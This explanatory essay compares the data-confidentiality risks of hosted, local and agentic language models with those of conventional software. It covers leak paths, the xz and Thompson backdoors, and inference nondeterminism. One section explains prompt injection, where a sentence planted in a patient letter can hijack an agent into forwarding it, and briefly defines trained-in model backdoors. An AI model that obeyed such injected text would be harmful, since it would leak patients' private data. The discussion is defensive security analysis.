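# Trusting opaque AI models with sensitive data, compared with conventional software

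## What happens to data given to an AI model

A large language model is an AI system that takes in text and produces text. People use these models to summarise, translate, draft and write programs, and give them medical letters, contracts, source code and sometimes passwords in the process. Conventional software handles the same material, but it follows instructions written by a programmer, which anyone with the source code can read. A language model's behaviour comes from training, in which its developer adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Nobody can yet work out everything the model will do from those numbers. Whether this makes a model riskier to trust with a secret than an ordinary program depends a good deal on where the model runs and what software surrounds it.

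Consider a clinic that wants a model to summarise letters about its patients. It can choose among three set-ups:

- (a) a hosted model, which runs on a provider's machines and which the clinic reaches over a network;
- (b) an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, on the clinic's own machine with no network connection;
- (c) the same local model working as an agent, with tools for reading and writing files, sending email and browsing the web.

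Hospitals face this choice. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for software that summarises health records, supports both hosted and local models and lets the institution choose. A hosted model needs less equipment but stronger contracts and network controls, while a local model requires the institution to package, monitor and upgrade it. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to (b) at University Hospital Bonn. In its pilot, the hospital ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on one server with eight graphics processors and gave it patient data without anonymising them. Staff reach the server over the hospital's internal network, and firewall rules block traffic to the outside.

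### One letter, from text to summary

Suppose someone gives an AI model a letter saying that a 61-year-old woman has chest pain on exertion and now takes bisoprolol. The letter first goes to the serving code, the conventional software that loads the model, feeds it input and handles its output. The serving code puts an instruction ("summarise this in five lines") before the letter and splits the combined text into tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. "Bisoprolol" might become three or four tokens. The instruction and the letter are now a single sequence of integers.

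Next comes inference, the running of a trained model on an input. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes them as sitting in groups called layers: the first layer processes the input, the next processes the result, and so on until the last one yields an output. For a language model that output is a score for every token in the vocabulary. In symbols,

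z = f_W(t₁, …, tₙ)

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens so far, W is the weights and z is the list of scores. The serving code converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Then it turns the new tokens back into text and shows the doctor a summary.

The function f_W takes in numbers and returns numbers. It contains no instruction for opening a file or a network connection, so the weights cannot send the letter anywhere. The weights also don't change during inference, so a letter enters them only if somebody later trains the model on it. However, the serving code makes copies of the letter in chat histories, logs and working memory. The data protection officer at Bonn required the hospital to delete chats within 30 days, and Nowak and colleagues treat prompts and server logs as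 data that need their own access rules.

A downloaded model, however, often includes more than weights. New designs may need their own Python code to run, which the developer ships with the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories of this kind on five model-sharing platforms. When a user loads such a model with the trust_remote_code setting enabled, the code runs with the same privileges as any other program on the machine, and an attacker could use it to copy files out. The paper illustrates this with DeepSeek-R1, the model in the Bonn pilot. Some older file formats, such as Python's pickle, can also run code when a program opens the file. The newer safetensors format holds only data, which removes the danger from the weights file but not from the accompanying code.

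### When the model has tools

In set-up (c), the serving code also includes what Rescorla calls an agent wrapper. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools with descriptions. If the model outputs ordinary text, the wrapper passes it to the user. If the output has a special structure naming a tool, it is a tool call, which is a request for the serving code to carry out an action. The wrapper carries out the action, feeds the result back to the model as further input, typically without notifying the user, and repeats the cycle until the model produces an ordinary answer.

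When an agent emails the bisoprolol summary to the woman's family doctor, the model produces text containing an address and a message, and conventional software then sends the email. The clinic can add a check between these two steps. Without one, the software uses the address the model produced, even if it is wrong.

### The ways out

Leaving aside theft of the machine, the letter can get out through the provider, the serving code, the model's output or a tool call.

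The provider of a hosted model receives the user's data. According to Rescorla, the provider may then misuse the data, an intruder may steal them, or a court may order their disclosure, as one did with more than 20 million OpenAI chat logs in the company's litigation with the New York Times. A set-up that looks local can carry the same risks if it involves a contractor. Rescorla's example is software that transcribes medical visits, where the parties include the patient, the doctor, the transcription company, the developer of the model and the supplier of the records system. If the transcription company runs the model on its own machines, it still receives the data, although the model's developer no longer does.

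The code that serves a model can leak data through malice or an ordinary bug, even when the model itself works properly. Examples of both came to light in 2026. LiteLLM is a package that passes requests from a program to various models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. They appear to have searched the machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to an outside address that resembled the company's own. Code in that position could just as easily have copied prompts. NIST's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a bug in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. An attacker could upload a model file whose stated size was larger than its actual size. Ollama then read past the end of the file into neighbouring memory, which might hold other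 users' conversations, and the attacker could have the result sent to a server of their choosing. By default Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but many users had changed that setting and exposed it to the internet.

Data can also leak more slowly through training, because a model can memorise parts of its training text and a later user may recover them. The same risk applies to local models if the clinic trains them on its own letters, as hospital researchers do to improve accuracy. The tuned weights then need the same protection as the letters. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) tested training on artificial radiology reports, which identify nobody, and found that they gave worse results.

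Outputs and tool calls can disclose the letter's contents to the wrong person even when the software works correctly. A summary meant for an employer may mention a psychiatric diagnosis. An agent looking up a drug interaction may include the patient's name in the search terms, which discloses it to the search engine. The model also receives its instructions and the letter as one sequence of tokens, so an attacker can put a sentence in the letter that works as an instruction. This is known as prompt injection. Rescorla reports demonstrations against Google's office software and against browsers operated by a model, and notes that there is no known robust defence. Nowak and colleagues argue that a local agent confined to internal clinical databases is at lower risk because it handles trusted data. That is reasonable for a database of lab results, but the clinic cannot control who writes the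 letters it receives from outside.

| How the letter gets out | (a) Hosted | (b) Local, offline | (c) Local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider stores or discloses it | Yes | No | Not the model's developer, but email and web services receive whatever the tools send |
| Malicious or faulty serving code | Yes, on machines the clinic cannot inspect | The code can copy letters or mix them up on the machine, but has no connection to send them over | Yes |
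| Training and memorisation | If the provider trains on customers' data | Only if the clinic trains on its letters and others then use the weights | As in (b) |
| Output or action reaches the wrong person | Through the summary | Through the summary, if staff pass it on | Through the summary and through any email, shared file or web request |

The same injected sentence can spoil the summary in column (b) and get the letter forwarded in column (c). The harm from a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has trained into a model so that it appears only under a hidden condition, also depends on the setup. If the model runs offline, a backdoor can affect only the text on the doctor's screen. Many agents combine the risks of (a) and (c), since they run on a hosted model and every file a tool reads goes to the provider as input.

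### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and sells access to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer has not fully published the training data and procedure. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that "open source" is a poor label for open-weight models, because in ordinary software the term means that people get everything they need to rebuild the program. The G7 digital ministers have proposed four tiers of openness. Models in the lower two tiers come with weights and the code to run them, and these tiers differ only in whether the licence restricts use. The upper two also include the training code and training data, but one of them allows a detailed description in place of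 data that the developer cannot legally or technically share.

Few prominent models rank above the lower tiers. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) applied the scheme to 68 models and found 28 closed, 20 with weights under a restrictive licence, 20 with weights under an open one, and none in either upper tier. Fully open models do exist, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) names OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia. It adds that even a user who has the data and the recipe normally cannot confirm that they produced the weights, because different machines round arithmetic differently.

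With open weights, the clinic can run the model itself, test it for as long as it likes and keep the same version. A provider can change a hosted model at any time, and could make it behave differently for one customer. But downloading the weights does not reveal what the developer trained the model on, and Rescorla considers it impractical for a customer to find malicious design by inspecting the weights. A clinic that sends its letters to a company hosting an open-weight model is still in set-up (a).

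### Verification, reliance and trust

Verifying a system means obtaining evidence, by a method others could repeat, that it has some stated property. For example, the clinic can verify that the machine in (b) has no network cable and no wireless card. Relying on a system means acting as though it will behave in a certain way, with something to lose if it does not. A doctor who reads only the summary before a consultation relies on it, whether or not anyone has verified anything. Trusting the maker means expecting that the people at the company will keep their word and are competent to do so.

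Keeping data safe and trusting a supplier are separate matters more often than everyday talk about "trusting AI" suggests. A clinic that uses a hosted model cannot verify how the provider handles the letter, so it has to trust the company's account of its own practices. Bonn's engineers, by contrast, designed their system on the assumption that some component was already compromised, so the hospital's confidence that data stay inside does not depend on trusting DeepSeek. Trusting an honest supplier may also not be enough. LiteLLM's maintainers appear to have been victims, because the evidence suggests that someone took over a publishing account. A user who had correctly judged the maintainers honest would still have installed the malicious version. Siddiq and colleagues describe the same danger for models, where users run code they have not read because the platform has a good reputation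 or the download count is high.

### Confidentiality and accuracy

The Bonn pilot measured both whether data stayed confidential and whether the model's output was accurate. The server passed every automated isolation test, and a week of monitoring detected no outside connection, but these checks did not cover accuracy. Of the 16 radiologists who had the model draft conclusions from their findings, 3 reported at least one critical error, meaning an invention, omission or false statement that could harm a patient if nobody corrected it. Nobody reported a critical error in six of the ten tasks, including translation and simplifying reports for patients, though only two people tried translation. The study was small (22 radiologists) and counted only the errors that users noticed, so the true rates could well be higher.

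Where a model runs doesn't predict how accurate it is. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, a small open-weight model that fits on a consumer graphics card matched a leading hosted model at extracting specified items from radiology reports. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, open-weight models did worse than the hosted GPT-5.3 Chat at detecting when a report rules out a finding. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* found that local models wrote acceptable discharge notes but did less well as cases grew more complex. The clinic would have to test candidate models on its own letters.

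A doctor can check the accuracy of an AI model's summary by comparing it with the original letter, but no such comparison can show whether the letter stayed confidential. The summary would read the same if the provider kept a copy of the letter or an agent typed the patient's name into a search engine.

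## How conventional software is checked, and how far

Long before anyone offered the clinic a language model, its staff used conventional software to store letters in a records system, back them up and email them to other doctors. Probably few of them asked for evidence that these programs kept the letters confidential. People usually defend this habit by saying that conventional software can be trusted with sensitive data because it is well understood, which nobody would say of a language model.

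Programmers write a patient records system for a purpose, and the rules of the programming language give each instruction a definite meaning. If a letter turns up in the wrong patient's file, a programmer can follow the instructions step by step, find the line that looks up the wrong record and correct it. Every customer then gets the correction with the next update. If the instructions and the rules of the language fully describe what happens when a program runs, it should be possible to work out the program's behaviour from those alone. *Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) traces this idea to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who in 1969 set out logical rules for reasoning about whether a program is correct.

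Many vendors keep their source code private and ship only a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. An expert can still reverse engineer the binary, working out from its instructions what the program does. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, argues that reverse engineering can yield a total description of an ordinary program's behaviour, and that nothing close to it exists for AI models.

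Rescorla is more cautious in *Do you know what your computer is running?*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork. Compiling removes the programmers' comments and the names they gave to functions and variables, so a decompiler, a tool that turns a binary back into source code, produces functions with names like func123a. Vendors can also deliberately scramble a program. But the analyst can run the program under a debugger, look at what it writes to the network and work backwards to how it computed those values, which is close to what the clinic would want to know. A determined analyst will usually succeed. Fully describing something as large as a records system is harder, and nobody would commission that for a routine purchase.

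### Trusting a program without trusting its vendor

The vendors of messaging apps such as Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage promise that even they can't read users' messages. But an app that encrypted every message correctly and also sent the vendor a copy would look the same to the user. Rescorla uses this example in *Why it's hard to trust software, but you mostly have to anyway* (2024), another post on the same blog, to ask what it would take to rely on a messaging app without relying on its vendor.

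A digital signature shows who published the app and that nobody has altered it since, but this does not help much when the question is whether to trust the publisher. The publisher might put malicious code in the version that everyone gets, or send a special version to one person. Rescorla describes a three-part programme for dealing with both threats, and the industry has worked towards it for about ten years.

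Some vendors publish their source code, and independent experts review it. If the reviewers are competent and honest, users can learn that they found nothing malicious in the published code. The reviewers may still have missed something, and the app on a user's phone may have been built from different code.

**Reproducible builds.** To check that the app was built from the published source, reviewers compile that source themselves and compare the result with the vendor's binary. This works only if the same source always produces the same binary, and by default it often doesn't. Different versions of a compiler can produce different binaries, and many binaries include the time of compilation. When Rescorla worked at Mozilla, a team there changed only the layout of the code in one of the Firefox browser's security libraries and expected the binary to stay the same. It changed because a few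 places in the code recorded their own line numbers. Once a vendor has removed such variation, a match shows that the binary came from the published source, provided that the compiler has not been compromised. It doesn't show that the source is harmless, or that a particular user received the binary that the reviewers compared.

In binary transparency, the vendor uses a public log to record a hash of every binary it releases. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The user's phone computes the hash of the app it has received and looks it up in the log, and reviewers do the same with the binary they built. A special version for one journalist would be missing from the log or show up as an extra entry. A malicious version sent to everybody would pass the check. The scheme also depends on somebody watching the log and drawing enough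 attention to a mismatch. Users must also trust the phone software that does the checking, which comes from Apple, Google or the phone's manufacturer.

Few programs have all three. When Rescorla wrote, neither Firefox nor Chrome had reproducible builds, as far as he could tell, although the Tor Browser, which derives from Firefox, did. Google kept transparency logs for some Android software, but no general log was in wide use. Web applications are even harder to check, because the browser fetches the code afresh from the publisher, often after the user has logged in, and the publisher can easily send one person different code. With an online records system, much of the program never leaves the vendor's machines. The clinic has no binary of that part to compare, so it is in much the same position as with the hosted model in set-up (a).

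### What reviewers miss

Firefox consists of tens of millions of lines of code. Rescorla calculates that reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take about a year. Reading at that speed would find few flaws. People read code for its general sense and miss small errors, as they do with misprints, and security flaws are often small errors. Colleagues review practically every line that goes into Firefox and Chrome, but both browsers still ship with many vulnerabilities.

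That record comes from cases where the author and reviewer are on the same side. Review is less reliable when the programmer wants to deceive the reviewer. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest, for example, wrote programs that looked innocent but misbehaved on a particular input. A malicious vendor can also exploit a vulnerability without planting one, by finding an accidental flaw in its own product and leaving it unfixed. If anyone notices, the vendor can say it was a bug.

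It is also unclear who should do the reviewing. Mozilla once imported several hundred thousand lines of Google's code for video calls, and according to Rescorla, nobody at Mozilla expected to really review it all. Some vendors pay for outside audits, but auditors don't usually assume their client is malicious.

Some flaws escape because nobody has thought of the property they violate. Böhme gives the example of Log4j, a widely used package that writes log entries for other programs. A feature that was on by default could fetch and load code from an outside server, so an attacker who could get the right text into a log entry could make the program load the attacker's code. In another case, people who received a screenshot cropped on a Google Pixel phone could recover the part the sender had cut off, such as a card number. Compilers can also introduce flaws. A programmer may write a line that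 overwrites a password in memory once the program has finished with it. The compiler finds that nothing reads the new value and removes the line as useless, so the password stays in memory even though the source code looks correct to a reviewer.

*On the Unreliability of Programs* takes this objection to its extreme by listing ways in which a computer can get "x + x equals 2 times x" wrong. In JavaScript, if x is the text "1" rather than the number, x + x gives "11" and 2 times x gives 2. The number may also be too large for the memory set aside for it, or the memory chip may be faulty, as the author's was for several years. Nobody can be completely certain of even one line of code. Still, programmers have identified and can test for almost every mechanism on the list, and nobody could give nearly as full an account of an unexpected sentence in a model's summary.

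### Thompson's compiler

Reviewers who read every line of the messaging app, find nothing wrong and compile it themselves still rely on the compiler, which is also a program. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, shows in four steps how someone could exploit this reliance.

1. It is possible to write a program that prints its own source code. The program stores a copy of its text as data and uses the copy to print both the instructions and the data. It can carry any amount of other code along with it.
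2. A compiler's binary can contain information that is absent from its source code. Thompson's compiler for the C language was itself written in C. To make it handle the symbol \v, which stands for a character called the vertical tab, a programmer first has to put the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source. Once the new binary is in place, the programmer can replace the 11 with \v, because the binary already translates \v as 11. Every later binary inherits the number, although it no longer appears anywhere in the source.
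3. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the source of the Unix login program and compiled it wrongly, so that login accepted an extra password. Anyone glancing at the compiler's source would have noticed.
4. Thompson therefore added a second piece of code, which recognised the source of the compiler itself and used the self-printing trick to insert both pieces. After compiling this version once and installing it, Thompson deleted both pieces from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean compiler source with the installed binary got another compiler with the backdoor, and that compiler put the extra password into login.

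Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The attack is also quite easy. For *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), Russ Cox obtained the original code from Thompson, 99 lines and a 20-line script, and ran it on a simulated 1970s machine. Thompson had once let another group of Unix developers copy the altered compiler to see whether they would find the backdoor. They noticed something wrong because a bug in Thompson's code made the compiler slightly larger each time it compiled itself, and they eventually got a clean one.

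There is now a defence, which Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, set out. Write X(s) for the binary that compiler X produces from source code s. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source, and B an unrelated compiler. The test is whether

A(s) = [B(s)](s)

with every bit the same. B(s) is a new compiler built from A's source. Its machine instructions will differ from A's, because B translates in its own way, but if A is honest the two should behave identically. Given the same source to compile, they should therefore produce identical files. If A inserts a backdoor when it compiles itself, only the left-hand side will contain it, unless B happens to insert exactly the same one. The test needs reproducible builds, and it cannot detect malice in the published source or in the processor. Within those limits it answers Thompson's attack,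 and anyone with a second compiler can repeat it.

In *The Software Industry IS the Problem* (2011), Kamp accepts Thompson's conclusion but notes that it applies equally to houses. People live in houses they did not build because builders are skilled and have faced punishment for shoddy work since Hammurabi. Software vendors mostly faced no such punishment, and Kamp wanted the law to make them liable for damage unless they gave customers the source code and the right to disable any part of it.

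### The xz backdoor

Attackers rarely need anything as clever as Thompson's compiler. Cox observes that hardly anyone checks whether the binaries they install match the published source, and that programmers routinely download and run strangers' code. An attacker exploited these habits four months after Cox wrote this.

The target was xz, a free compression library that comes with most versions of Linux. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan started sending in small, useful improvements. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, was struggling to keep up and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Other accounts, which appear nowhere else on the internet, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and was publishing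 releases from March 2023.

In February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor's machine code to the public repository, hidden in compressed files presented as test files for the library. The next day's release included an altered build script that was not in the repository. When the makers of some Linux versions built their packages from the release, the script unpacked the code and inserted it into the library. On those systems the program that handles remote logins also loads xz. Anyone who knew how to send the backdoor a hidden command at the start of a connection could run any code on the machine without logging in.

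The three-part programme would not have stopped this backdoor. The source was public, but reviewers had no reason to open what looked like damaged test files, and the script that activated them was missing from the repository, where people normally read the code. Anyone rebuilding the package from the official release would have reproduced the backdoor. A transparency log would have confirmed that everyone received the same backdoored version. Comparing the release with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but releases often contain legitimate extra files of that kind.

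Andres Freund found the backdoor because logins on a test system were using too much processor time. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message in which he made it public on 29 March 2024, reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A tool that checks programs for memory errors had also reported problems in xz. Developers at Red Hat had seen similar errors weeks before, and Jia Tan had put out a new release with a misleading explanation and a version of the backdoor less likely to trigger them. Freund, who is not a security researcher, recorded the instructions that the processor carried out with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two recordings began to differ. He had to be careful because the backdoor switched itself off when it detected certain debugging tools.

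The discovery was inadvertent (The Intercept, 2024). The backdoor had been released five weeks earlier and had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not yet many important machines. Nobody knows how many similar attempts have succeeded. Openwall (2024), which hosts the mailing list that Freund wrote to, noted two weeks later that the OpenJS Foundation had also reported being the target of a failed takeover attempt.

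The response to the discovery reflects better on conventional software. Debian went back to an older version the day it learned of the backdoor. One developer extracted the injected code so that others could study it, and another wrote a script to test whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable. Freund's message lists the files involved and the conditions under which the backdoor ran, and readers could check each point themselves.

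### Counting the paths

Perhaps enough testing could find what reviewers miss. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, calculate how much testing that would take. Whenever a program reaches an instruction such as "if the patient is under 18, do this, otherwise do that", it can continue in two ways. Two such branches give four possible paths through the program and three give eight. A program of M lines with a branch every N lines has

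2^(M/N)

paths. Symons and Horner put the average at about one branch every ten lines, so a program of 1,000 lines has 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. At one test per second, trying them all would take some 10^13 times the lifetime of the universe. A machine that ran a million tests a second would bring this down to ten million lifetimes, and 1,000 lines is a very short program.

One estimate puts the practical limit for testing every path at about 300 lines, which it says someone could test in five to ten years. That limit is slightly too high. A 300-line program with 30 branches has about a billion paths, which would take 34 years to test at one a second. The program would have to be about 280 lines to be tested within ten years. This difference hardly matters for programs of several million lines.

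Symons and Horner consider several replies. One is to have a second program run the tests, but that program needs testing too. Another is model checking, in which software checks a simplified model of a program against stated rules. This works when the program matches the model, but they argue that showing a match generally takes about as much work as testing every path. They do accept that testing can certify a program for conditions identical to those tested. Pacemaker manufacturers therefore keep their software simple, with so few branches that they can test every path.

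A large program may be understandable even though it has too many paths to test them all. Someone who sees that ten branches only affect the colour of a button need not test them in every combination with the code that encrypts messages. A mathematical proof can also cover all the paths at once. The number of paths is a poor guide to how well people understand a system. A typical language model has very few branches, because during inference it performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions for each token, whatever the letter contains. It has fewer paths than the clinic's records system but is far harder to explain.

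### Old flaws that AI found in 2026

AI models have recently shown more clearly how much human reviewers had missed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave its model a program's source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report with an input that demonstrated the fault. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

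A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, shows how extensive testing can miss a fault. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535, a value the programmers also used to mean "no slice". Ordinary frames have a handful of slices, but an attacker can construct one with so many that a real slice gets the number 65,535. The program then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of the picture and writes to memory it should not touch. Automated testing tools had run this code five million times, VentureBeat reports, but never with a frame that had enough slices to trigger the fault.

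Other well-inspected programs also had vulnerabilities that inspection had missed. Beauceron Security's *Claude Mythos signals a new era in AI-driven security* (2026) reports that the same model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, all of which Mozilla then fixed. It also quotes the firm's David Shipley as saying that a skilled human could have found every one of them. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) describes two serious flaws that had been in the core of PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites, for more than ten years. A team using an OpenAI model found them in August, and a separate team using a Google model found them too within days.

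Finding flaws is now easier than dealing with them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic's project had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by 2 November. An outside analyst counted 5,276 in its public register as real and distinct, and 217 as fixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of the project's reports and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot on six open-source projects that used much stricter filtering. The pilot's system flagged 9,791 possible problems, and the maintainers received 99 reports and had fixed 55 by 15 November, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový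 software*.

The error rate depends heavily on whether a mechanical check exists. When an earlier Anthropic model reported 112 memory errors in Firefox, all 112 were real, because a standard tool detects such errors when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues had chosen this kind of flaw partly for that reason. Deciding whether an oddity in curl endangers anyone takes more judgement. Where the check exists, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the report, since anyone can run the program on the input that triggers the error and watch it crash.

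### What remains of the difference

Conventional software is less well understood than its defenders suppose. Most people run binaries that nobody has checked against source code, and flaws have survived for decades in some of the most carefully examined programs. If a program is well understood only when someone has examined it and knows what it will do, much of the software in the clinic is not well understood.

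But programmers have known ways to check a particular part of a program when there is a reason to. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether the serving code for its local model ever sends text to an outside address. A programmer can search for the instructions that open network connections, trace what leads to them, and then run the software and record its traffic. The findings refer to particular lines in a particular version, so a second programmer can examine the same lines and dispute them, and another hospital can compare hashes to see whether it has the same version. If the programmer finds a fault, one correction removes it for everyone who installs it. For a few small programs, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, researchers have gone further and mathematically proved important properties under stated assumptions.

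Only some of these methods work on a model's weights. A hash can show that the clinic has the same weights file as everyone else, so binary transparency works as well for a model as for a messaging app. But if a model alters the summary whenever a letter mentions a politician, the file has no line stating that rule for a reviewer to find, report and delete. All the methods above do apply to the serving code. In set-up (c), a reviewer could establish that this code sends email only to the addresses the model produces, but not which addresses the model will produce.

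## Why randomness is not the main difference

People often say that AI models differ from conventional software because software is deterministic and models are not. A program gives the same result for the same input, whereas a model may answer the same question differently each time. In September 2025, Anthropic described the tools that agents use as a contract between "deterministic systems and non-deterministic agents". The computing magazine ACM Queue cites models' "inherently probabilistic nature" as one cause of their false statements and their vulnerability to injected instructions.

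Most hosted models can give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can remove nearly all of this variation, but doing so does not make the model any easier to understand.

### Four properties

A system is deterministic if the same input on the same machine and set-up always gives the same output. Reproducibility is a stronger requirement that different machines also give the same output, bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues note that people often confuse the two. To calculate a × b + c, for example, one machine may round once at the end, while another rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Each machine gives the same answer every time, but the two answers can differ in the last digit. A clinic that replaces only its graphics card might therefore get a different summary of the same letter.

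Predictability means that someone can know a system's output without running it, and intelligibility means that someone can know why the system produces that output. Determinism guarantees neither. A hash function gives the same fingerprint for a file on every machine, and every step of the calculation is public, but nobody can predict the fingerprint without computing it. Conversely, a doctor who has read a few hundred of a model's summaries may correctly predict that the next one will open with the patient's age and sex, without knowing why.

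Lee (2021) points out in *Determinism* that whether a system is deterministic also depends on what counts as its input. Anthropic's example of deterministic software is a function that fetches the weather in New York. It works the same way every time but returns different temperatures on different days, so it is deterministic only if the weather counts as one of its inputs.

### Drawing the next token

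Most of the variation that users notice comes from sampling, the step in which the serving code picks a token at random according to the model's scores. Suppose the summary of the clinic's letter so far reads "Chest pain on", and only three tokens have a real chance of coming next. The serving code turns each score z into a probability with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the probabilities favour the highest score.

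| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exertion | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| effort | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| exercise | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The serving code then draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.665 gives "exertion", one from there to 0.910 gives "effort", and a higher number gives "exercise". A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so by convention the serving code takes the token with the highest score.

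The draw usually relies on an ordinary program that computes a random-looking series of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed gives the same series on the same machine. The summaries vary because the serving code uses a new seed for each request. So this part of the variation comes from a setting in conventional software, and whoever controls the serving code can remove it by reusing the same seed.

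Customers of hosted models have had less control. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed that customers could set to make outputs "mostly" identical. In its demonstration, five requests with the same seed, a temperature of 0 and the same identifier for OpenAI's set-up produced four different texts. Some newer models no longer offer these settings. Anthropic rejects any temperature other than the default for Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, and tells customers that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers cannot set a temperature while a model's reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra.

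### Rounding and server load

With a temperature of 0 there is no draw, so the remaining variation must come from the scores themselves. Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the rest. They work in binary, where 0.1 has no exact form, just as one third has none in decimal. In the 64-bit format that most programs use,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

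0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

When a computer adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the total depends slightly on the order. Starting with 0.1 + 0.2 gives a little more than 0.3, and the error carries through to the total, while starting with 0.2 + 0.3 gives exactly 0.5. The order can matter far more when the numbers differ greatly in size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Language models add up long lists of numbers at every layer, often in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

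Thinking Machines Lab showed that parallel processing on the graphics processor is not the main reason the order changes between two identical requests. Many engineers had blamed it because thousands of parallel calculations may finish in a different order each time. But repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives the same bits every time, and the calculations in ordinary language-model inference behave the same way.

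The order of addition changes because the server handles requests from several customers together as a batch, which is much more efficient than handling them one by one. Suppose the calculation for the clinic's letter includes a sum of 1,000 numbers. When the batch is large, each part of the processor can do one whole sum. When it is small, some parts would sit idle, so the software may split the sum into four groups of 250 and add the four subtotals at the end. This changes the rounding, so the letter gets slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is.

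In this mechanism, only the batch size matters, and nothing from other customers' requests enters the sum. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference, describes another effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Those parts have limited capacity, so other requests in the batch can affect which parts a token goes through.

Usually these differences are too small to change the text. If the top candidate for the next token scores 2 and the second scores 1, an error in the last digit doesn't change which is chosen. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). Every later token depends on the chosen one, so the rest of the text may differ too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this by sending 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time and then again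 under load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens at the start, and some matched for all 512. Once one token differed, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". From the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

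The company then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

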